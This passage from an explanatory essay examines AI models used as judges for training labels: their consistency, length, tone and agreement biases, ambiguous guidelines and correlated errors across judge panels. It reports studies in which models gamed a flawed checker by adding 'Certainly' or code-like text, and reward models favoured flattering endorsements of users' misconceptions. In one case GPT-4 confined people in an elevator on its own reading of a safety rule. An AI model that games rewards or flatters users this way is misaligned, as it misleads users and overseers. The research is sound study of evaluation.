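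Later models do better on many labeling tasks. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labeled, such as rating how "pro innovation" a speech is, and found its labels generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators. It also reports that the results didn't depend on the exact prompting strategy, whereas in Microsoft's 2023 experiments, paraphrases of one prompt produced quite different levels of agreement. The tasks differ too much to show that newer models have solved the problem for preference labels.

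An AI judge that follows written guidelines closely will also enforce their mistakes. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4 sorted requests into those to refuse and those to answer, which works poorly when a question has both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the electrical details needed to ignite fireworks. For GPT-5, the company therefore changed the training to penalize unsafe content in the answer, more heavily for serious violations, and to reward safe answers for being helpful. More accurate grading under the old rules wouldn't have fixed the problem, because those rules judged the request instead of the answer.

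### Does an AI judge repeat its own verdicts?

In its 2023 account, OpenAI also promised more consistent labels, because people may interpret a policy differently or take longer to absorb a change. Using one AI judge removes differences between labelers. But the same judge may give different verdicts on the same item, as Techdirt suggested at the time. A user could then reasonably complain that their post was removed while an identical one stayed up.

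How often an AI judge repeats its verdict depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a temperature of 0, the model should always pick the most probable word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

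An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0. In one experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 32% of the time, which is close to what an eight-to-two split would produce. Across all 50 pairs, two runs disagreed 6.4% of the time. The instability affected close calls but didn't change which chatbot won the overall comparison in any run.

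Smaller judges with random sampling switched on were much less stable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on several tasks. On chatbot comparisons, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Its agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Two people comparing chatbot answers from the same benchmark reached 0.48. By this measure, repeated runs of one judge were only slightly more consistent than a pair of human labelers.

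Turning off random sampling ensures that a judge gives the same verdict each time, but not that the verdict is right. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using each judge to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. The table shows the judges' accuracy against human labels. Accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones are averaged, so guessing would score 50%.

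| Judge | One run with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off made accuracy slightly worse, though the difference is too small to mean much. A majority vote helped all three judges, since some of their errors were random and cancelled out. Soft labels give the developer a sign that a case was close. Turning sampling off removes that sign, because the judge gives a single answer even when its sampled answers would have split two to one.

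*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored each of 300 answers three times on a 100-point scale and repeated its exact score on 97% of them. Yet its scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human labelers and correlated only weakly with them (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A developer who tested only for repetition would have rated this judge almost perfect. The answers came from a very weak chatbot, so the size of the error may not carry over to modern systems.

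Majority voting can become expensive on close cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) took the majority of 50 runs as a judge's settled verdict and found that recovering that verdict with 95% probability required 11 runs on average. At Google's 2023 prices, 11 runs would have cost 66 cents, about as much as one human label. Prices have changed since, and a developer could do extra runs only for cases where the first few disagree.

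Whether this instability matters depends on how the labels are used. In training, random reversals, like random clicks by labelers, shrink the gaps between scores without favoring one kind of answer. They are more of a problem when a company ranks similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgments ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

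Nobody can yet tell from these studies whether AI judges are more consistent than people, because the studies seldom gave a person the same item twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the benchmarks they used contain no repeat labels from the same person. The closest comparison is from Feng and colleagues, who found that swapping the order of two answers changed the best models' choices somewhat less often than people's. This suggests that strong AI judges are more consistent than people, but not by much.

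### Fatigue, drift and deadlines

AI judges remove fatigue. A moderator may read the last post of a shift less carefully than the first, but a language model processes each prompt separately, so earlier items don't affect it unless the developer includes them in the prompt. This follows from how the software works, so it doesn't depend on the consistency studies.

AI judges also reduce the distress that labeling causes, but don't eliminate it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden* mentions reports that OpenAI's contractors had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label disturbing text, and that some workers suffered lasting trauma. An AI judge can do most of that reading. People still have to label the golden set, and OpenAI wants them to focus on complex edge cases, so each item they label may be harder.

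Gradual drift disappears as long as the developer keeps the same model and the same prompt. Labelers in OpenAI's 2019 project changed their scores as they got used to better outputs, but a fixed judge doesn't learn from the outputs it has rated. Labels can still shift suddenly when the developer switches to a newer judge. The developer can measure the shift by having both judges label the same sample, and relabel the whole dataset if necessary. InstructGPT's researchers had no cheap way to relabel their data when they revised their instructions, so their labels came from several versions of the guideline.

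AI judges removed only part of the time pressure on labeling. Contractors gave human labelers an incentive to rush by setting timers and paying per task, and that incentive doesn't apply to an AI judge. But computing time costs money, so developers often limit how much a judge can reason before it answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the limit was 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, which was the lowest setting Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. Developers choose this limit themselves and can easily change it, whereas Google's raters worked under time limits enforced by its contractors.

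More reasoning may not help much. Feng and colleagues found that it made judges only slightly more consistent. It also can't replace a missing source. For example, a judge without a search engine or a medical reference can't look up the right dose of lisinopril, however long it reasons.

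## Which labeling failures did AI judges inherit?

Many AI judges favor the same surface features that mislead human labelers, though they don't get tired. A judge can inherit a failure from people through training, the guideline or the way a developer chooses the judge.

A judge can learn a labeling failure from human labels. Developers train some judges directly on people's choices, as Zheng and colleagues did with Vicuna-13B. Many others are chat models that went through RLHF before anyone used them as judges.

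A judge can also go wrong because it works from the same unclear guidelines as human labelers. If its prompt contains OpenAI's phrase "high stakes domain", it has to answer the same question about the tenant's email that Ana and Ben disagreed on, even if its training used no human labels.

Developers also choose judges and prompts by how well they agree with human labels. Feng and colleagues point out that almost all benchmarks for AI judges rely on such labels. Selecting for agreement favors a judge or prompt that repeats the labelers' mistakes, even if the judge never learned from their labels.

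Selection may matter less when the developer compares whole models instead of prompts. Feng and colleagues ranked 13 models by consistency, without human labels. The consistency measures correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 (1 is perfect) with the models' results on two established benchmarks, one of which includes wrong answers deliberately made attractive.

### Length

OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines warned labelers against overly long answers. But a labeler can see at a glance which answer is longer, and longer answers often contain more useful information.

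*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well length predicts the preferred answer. In WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared long answers to questions, they preferred the longer one 55.7% of the time. That is only slightly above chance, and some of those longer answers presumably deserved to win.

The reward model trained on these labels relied on length much more heavily. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked its predictions during training. On most pairs, it gave the two answers nearly equal scores, which suggests that it had trouble learning what separated them. When it did predict a clear winner, it usually picked the longer answer. Most of its confident errors were on pairs where the shorter answer should have won, so length was evidently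 one of the few features it could learn easily.

A chat model trained against this reward model went from 100 tokens per answer to 230. Only 2% of the increase in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length, and the rest came from longer answers.

The formulas for RLHF help explain how a slight preference for longer answers could have such a large effect. If length were all the reward model had learned, a 55.7% preference for the longer answer would correspond to a score gap of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. With the KL penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the odds of the longer answer would rise by a factor of e^(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300, at the theoretical optimum. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and the reward model had learned other things too, but the calculation shows that a weak preference for length among labelers can produce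 a strong one in the model.

The same experiments provide early evidence on AI judges. Singhal and colleagues trained a second chat model with a reward based only on length, and had a panel of AI judges compare both models with the starting model. The judges preferred the length-trained model 56% of the time and the normally trained one 58% of the time. Length alone does not explain these preferences. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty pushed the length-trained model toward more descriptive answers, since repetitive padding would have taken it too far from its earlier behavior.

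Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, isolated length more directly. They had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to an answer without changing its meaning. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the padded answers scored on average about 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale across nine sets of questions. In a separate check, people rated the rewritten answers about as good as the originals. The judge's preference for padding is small, and on these answers it doesn't seem to match a human preference.

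Larger judges may be harder to sway. Xu and colleagues tested five flattering cues, including added length, on seven judges. The cues raised scores by an average of 0.24 points with Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.02 with GPT-4.1, but the effects didn't shrink steadily with model size.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

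Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers had to mark on the form whether each response was factually incorrect, so the criterion was clear. Tone was a stand-in for accuracy, and a labeler who doesn't check the facts has little else to judge by.

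Asking directly about errors is still better than asking for an overall impression. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with other workers' reports of errors. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did, so a reward model trained on overall scores would learn relatively little about accuracy. Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though people may perceive a good answer as more assertive because it is good.

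InstructGPT's labelers seem to have preferred the opposite tone, since they rewarded hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin. The instructions may explain the difference. OpenAI asked its labelers to reward humility, while Hosking and colleagues let people rate quality by whatever criteria they thought important. If instructions do have this effect, a developer can use them to change which tone labelers favor, but may overcorrect.

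There is less evidence on what happens after labeling. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. But the models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, using a different method. The researchers didn't test a reward model directly.

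Xu and colleagues came closest to testing whether confidence misleads AI judges when they added a sentence claiming that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 0.78 points, more than any other flattering cue, while adding a plausible academic citation raised them by only 0.02. But a claim of careful revision is not quite the same as a confident tone, and the researchers didn't test whether the claim would also sway people. So there is good evidence that confidence misleads human labelers, but only a hint that AI judges share this failure.

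### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's human labels for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or assertive, then tested which features predicted people's choices.

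Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates its bias toward agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details, while each endorsement was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still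 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern when they compared the endorsements with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The workers didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up, so their errors suggest that the endorsements fooled them, not that they liked seeing their own views confirmed. A labeler who talks to the model as a user, as Anthropic's did, could make either kind of error.

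A newer analysis from Meta narrows the claim that labelers reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a response should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI judge to assess how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

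| Dataset | Who chose | No difference in agreement | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assistant | Crowdworkers | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, labelers favored agreement mainly where it was appropriate. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena visitors favored agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people leaned slightly against agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to who made the choices and what the task required.

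Developers often use Chatbot Arena votes to train judges or measure their quality, which risks producing judges that favor agreeing with the user in just the cases where agreement does harm. Labels like those in Community Alignment carry much less of this risk. But even when agreement is nearly always justified in the training data, a reward model could learn to favor it without learning to check whether the user is right.

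The figures also depend on the AI judge that produced them. It agreed with the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples, and two other AI judges found gaps in the same direction. But if all three judges were too lenient toward the same kind of claim, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a guideline can make an AI judge reward sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

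The researchers picked 20 values that were likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that followed the rubric, and another with a judge that favored the opposite value. The copies trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite value and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap of about three points between the two sets of copies was still growing when training ended. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

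The judge's rubric caused the difference in this experiment, since nobody collected new human labels. The meaning of "supportive" was left open, and Claude Opus treated support as agreement, as a human labeler could easily do. Human labels may still have influenced the result indirectly, because Claude Opus had learned from human feedback.

An instruction can also reduce a reward model's bias toward agreement, even when that bias comes partly from training. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model the same responses, but first added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model then picked truthful responses more often.

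### People and judges on the same answers

Most of these studies tested people and AI judges on different sets of answers, so they can't show which is more biased. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both on the same manipulated answers. Suppose researchers add a fake reference to one of two equally good answers and show the pair to both groups. If the reference swayed 10% of the people and 30% of the models, the models would be more vulnerable to that trick.

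*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of bias in AI judges, cites work by Chen and colleagues and another team on three weaknesses: overlooking logical errors, deferring to cited authorities, and favoring attractive presentation. A hurried labeler might show all three. But this kind of test can only show whether people and models share a weakness, not whether the models got it from people.

Feng and colleagues also tested the consistency of people and AI judges on the same task. On complex questions, people's 30 verdicts on six answers needed an average of 6.5 changes to form a coherent ranking. The test doesn't show whether length, tone or anything else caused the contradictions.

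### When the guideline is unclear

An AI judge with no learned bias would still have to interpret vague rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares guidelines for AI with laws. A rule can be ambiguous as written, because its words are vague or conflict with another rule. A clear rule can also become ambiguous when someone applies it to a case its author didn't foresee.

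Their opening example uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator during a deadly epidemic, and that a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there now risked more harm than good. GPT-4 had changed how it weighed confinement against infection under the same rule.

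Constitutional AI has the same difficulty. One of Anthropic's principles was to choose the response that was less risky for humanity in the long run. He et al. point out that a judge could take this to favor paternalistic action even if it leaves the user somewhat worse off. A judge applying the rule "minimize harm" might count only physical injury in one case and include damage to reputation in the next.

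To measure ambiguity, the researchers had a panel of models decide whether responses complied with a rule, and calculated the entropy of the verdicts. For a yes/no question on which a share p of the panel votes yes,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures how much a panel of models disagrees, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 1 for an even split. He and colleagues used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat to test two ways of reducing disagreement, both borrowed from law. The first was to revise a rule repeatedly, much as a government agency clarifies a statute. The second was to keep the rule unchanged and tell the models how to interpret it, much as courts follow canons of interpretation. Both made the panel significantly more consistent.

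Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those named. This canon could help with OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains, which ends in "etc." An AI judge told to read the list this way would probably leave out a question about the history of aspirin, because it isn't much like a request for medical advice. The tenant's email would still be hard to classify.

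As with labelers, agreement among the models on a panel doesn't prove that they read the rule as its authors meant it. A revision could lead every model to the same wrong interpretation, and models that learned from similar text may already share an assumption. A split vote is therefore a useful warning that a guideline may be unclear, but a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that it is clear.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and collected answers from twelve leading models. They compared the answers with model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The models violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly.

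The researchers traced part of the disagreement to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones. But model families also differed systematically in the values they prioritized, so some of the disagreement may reflect how developers trained their models rather than what the specifications say. The method used by He and colleagues isolates ambiguity better because every model on their panel judges the same responses by the same rule.

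A judge that gets only the written rule also lacks the explanations that OpenAI's labelers could get in their chat room. He et al. note that courts can consult records of why lawmakers adopted a statute and must follow earlier rulings, while constitutional AI offers no record of its authors' reasoning. A developer could put past decisions and the reasons for them in the judge's prompt.

### Looking for bias inside the judge

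Xu and colleagues also examined what happens inside a judge when a surface cue changes its score. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. They recorded the judge's activations for an ordinary answer and for a version with a misleading cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They used pairs in which the cue had changed the score substantially.

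The differences between the two sets of activations pointed in similar directions for the same kind of cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, three to five of the thousands of available directions captured most of the effect of each kind of cue. The pattern became clearer in later layers.

Finding such a direction doesn't show that it affects the score, so the researchers changed the activations as the judge ran:

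new activations = old activations + α × bias direction.

A positive α made the judge score an ordinary answer as if it contained the misleading cue, and a negative α made it score an answer containing the cue almost as if the cue were absent. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue worked better than a random one but less well than the matching one, so the biases seem to partly overlap.

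This is good evidence that some biases correspond to particular directions in a judge's activations and that an engineer can strengthen or weaken them. But Xu and colleagues steered judges for only three of their seven kinds of cue, and all three were unfavorable to the answer. They present steering as a causal test rather than a way to repair judges. Their results also don't establish that a judge normally produces biased scores only through these directions.

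The activations may be more useful as a warning system. A simple formula based on them predicted which answers the judge would mark down unfairly, even on three sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used to build it. Given one answer that the judge would mark down unfairly and one that it wouldn't, the formula would tell which was which about 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a language model that read only the text. A developer could use these warnings to choose which labels a person should check. This requires access to the judge's activations, which developers normally lack when they use another company's model over the internet.

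### Inheritance or coincidence?

People and AI judges can share a bias that didn't come from labels. Language models first learn from text, mostly from the web, where detailed answers are often better than short ones and people who know a subject often write with confidence. A model could learn these associations before it is trained on any preference labels.

Two of Singhal and colleagues' other datasets make this more plausible for length. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the answer with more upvotes was the longer one 59.6% of the time. Its users had no guideline or deadline, yet they favored length somewhat more than WebGPT's labelers did. In the other dataset, a model wrote one answer after a prompt that encouraged helpfulness and another after a prompt that discouraged it, and the first automatically counted as better, without anyone comparing the two. The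 first answer was longer 63.1% of the time, the highest rate of the three datasets.

The evidence on sycophancy is mixed too. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Some kinds then increased during reinforcement learning. The reward model did not remove the sycophancy, as a reward model that strongly penalized it should have.

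The best way to separate the causes is to change the labels and see whether the bias changes with them. Singhal and colleagues did this by removing pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with similar differences in length, and then training new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| Source of the preferences | Correlation of reward and length, before and after balancing | Accuracy, before and after balancing |
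|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's labelers | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange upvotes | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| Prompts, with no labeler | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

Stack Exchange is the clearest case of a bias that depends on the labels, because its reward model lost the preference for length but remained well above the 50% expected by chance. WebGPT's new reward model was barely better than chance, so it may have lost its preference for length because it had learned almost nothing. Balancing hardly helped for the answers written from prompts, perhaps because that reward model relied on other features that tend to accompany length, such as a fuller explanation.

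A similar experiment could settle the question for AI judges. Researchers would take a model trained only on web text and measure how often it preferred a padded answer to an equally good original. They would then train one copy on ordinary human labels and another on labels balanced for length, and repeat the measurement. If the web-text model chose the padded answer 58% of the time, the copy with ordinary labels 70%, and the copy with balanced labels 59%, web text would account for eight of the 20 points above chance, and the length bias in the ordinary labels would account for most of the other 12.

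Researchers could also record activations at each stage of training to see whether the direction for length exists before the model learns from any labels. Xu and colleagues looked only at finished judges. To test for biases that might come from how prompts are selected, a developer could choose one prompt based on agreement with labelers and another based on agreement with the people who wrote the guideline, then test both on the same padded answers.

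## Which labeling failures did AI judges make worse, and which are new?

A developer who doubts a single label can ask several labelers the same question and take the majority's choice. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on some pairs in OpenAI's summary project, where a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. Pooling removes the mistakes that labelers make separately, but not the ones they share. AI judges make extra votes cheap, but they share many of their mistakes, so each extra vote adds less than it seems to.

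### What three labelers could fix

If three independent judges are each right 72% of the time, their majority vote is right about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). OpenAI's labelers gained five percentage points from majority voting instead of nine. Errors the labelers shared could explain the shortfall, and so could noise in the researchers' own labels.

If the three labelers had given the same answer on about 44% of the pairs and answered independently on the rest, their majority would have reached 77%. Two labelers would then have agreed about 77% of the time, but they actually agreed 72%.

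Random error explains OpenAI's agreement rates better than shared error does. Two researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If each pair has a verdict that most researchers would favor, and each researcher departs from it at random, then a researcher matches that verdict about 84% of the time and a labeler about 82%. The majority of three labelers would match it 92% of the time but agree with any one researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. Two labelers would agree with each other 71% of the time. The 78% and 71% predictions are both within two points of what OpenAI observed. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard and combines rates from different parts of the data, so it doesn't rule out shared error, but it suggests the labelers needn't have shared many mistakes.

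A majority vote across three runs of the same AI judge can correct inconsistent labels on close calls. But if the judge misreads a rule the same way in every run, adding more runs won't correct the error.

### Panels of different judges

Developers can instead pool judges from different companies. To measure how much independent evidence such a panel provides, researchers use a formula from survey statistics:

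effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with unrelated errors count as ten votes, and ten with identical errors count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When the judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more alike and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

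Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test on pairs of chatbot responses. They used five small open models with two prompts each and, separately, three of the strongest models of 2026. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for a panel that checks labels for online shopping data.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
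| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three strong models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their few errors overlapped heavily. Some of the overlap may come from errors in the reference labels. A judge that is 92% accurate differs from the reference on 8 pairs in 100. If the reference is wrong on 3 of those, three judges that label those pairs correctly will appear to make the same 3 mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this check for the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect of a few bad labels.

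Kohli estimates that a panel of people provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favors people because their majority answer counts as correct, even when most of them misread a sentence.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the others, but a developer needs trusted labels to identify that judge. The larger danger is overconfidence. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred responses with rejected ones, and in up to 28% of their tests the difference looked statistically significant only because the analysis counted each judge's vote as separate evidence.

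### The same rubric, the same errors

Judges with different designs might fail on different items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All of the judges applied the same criteria to 5,003 human-labeled items from seven benchmarks.

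On Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales, three language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. If the errors were unrelated, the expected rate would be 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Pooling the judges' verdicts brought no clear gain over using the most accurate judge alone.

Some of these errors are disputable. On benchmarks with several human raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. The judges' labels may have matched those of a reasonable minority.

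Missing conventions are another possible cause. The judges read Rao and Callison-Burch's versions of the criteria, while the human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions. On essays by people learning English, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and the three language models. The raters may have known how good a learner's essay must be to score high, much as OpenAI's labelers learned from practice what "essence" meant. But the Decider read the same text as Jev and was about as accurate on the essays as the human raters, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation.

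### When a model learns the misreading

If a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer every time, training can teach a model to give such answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models on arithmetic with a deliberately damaged checker.

When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up almost as good. They also recovered when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because they stopped using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving too early. When it accepted anything containing "python", they learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did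 not predict which outcome followed.

If a guideline requires correct doses but an AI judge accepts any answer that advises the reader to ask a doctor, the chat model can earn the reward with that advice alone, and training does not push it to get the dose right. A group of labelers might make the same mistake, but if some of them look up the dose, the wrong answer sometimes loses. Egashira and colleagues used a checker with a planted flaw, not an AI judge, so their experiment shows how the damage happens but not how common it is.

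*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites a study in which AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds don't apply to preference labels in general. OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers only about 77% of the time, and their labels still produced better summaries.

### Disagreement that no longer shows

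AI judges can also hide that people want different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how often labelers disagreed in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with four labelers per pair. Labelers favored different responses on 39% of the pairs, excluding those on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five labelers per pair, the figure was 24%. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings.

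| Heading | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other acts the part |
| Style | Length, format, complexity, taste | A 356-word and a 53-word response about whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Refusals | Safety, capabilities, complying or refusing, two ways of refusing | One response rejects physical discipline for pets and the other describes acceptable forms |
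| Errors | False or broken output | A response recommends an unsuitable method for a math problem |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the contested cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A guideline could settle some of these disputes by stating how long a response should be. Others reflect differences in what users want, so any rule would disappoint some of them.

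Zhang and colleagues then gave the pairs to an AI judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which labelers agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The researchers also tried to pick out contested pairs by looking for small gaps in standard reward models' scores, but this did slightly worse than guessing.

Human labeling often hid disagreement too, since many projects collected only one label per pair. But those labels came from different people, so disagreement could still show up across similar pairs. Suppose 73% of labelers prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, and a developer collects one label for each of 100 such pairs. About 73 labels will favor the short answer and 27 the long one, and the reward model will learn a moderate preference. An AI judge that always sides with the majority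 will favor the short answer in all 100. Training on the judge's probabilities for each answer, instead of its single choices, could preserve the split only if those probabilities matched the share of people who prefer each answer.

A panel of AI judges is a poor guide to how much people disagree. In Kohli's experiment, the judges disagreed somewhat more on items that divided people, but the correlation was only 0.30. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts both the average rating and how widely ratings will vary, but they needed several human labels for each pair to train it.

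On contested pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, one that clearly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time. Under OpenAI's rules, a hard refusal was supposed to contain only that statement and an apology. If a developer trained a model on those rules and tested it with this judge, the model could lose because it followed them.

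### Familiar words and written definitions

Guidelines often give everyday words a special meaning. Political scientists write guidelines called codebooks, which define the categories for sorting documents. Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may rely on what it learned about a concept in training instead of the codebook's definition. Suppose a codebook counts petitions as "protest" but excludes strikes. A model that uses the everyday meaning will mislabel both, though its labels will look sensible to anyone who hasn't read the codebook.

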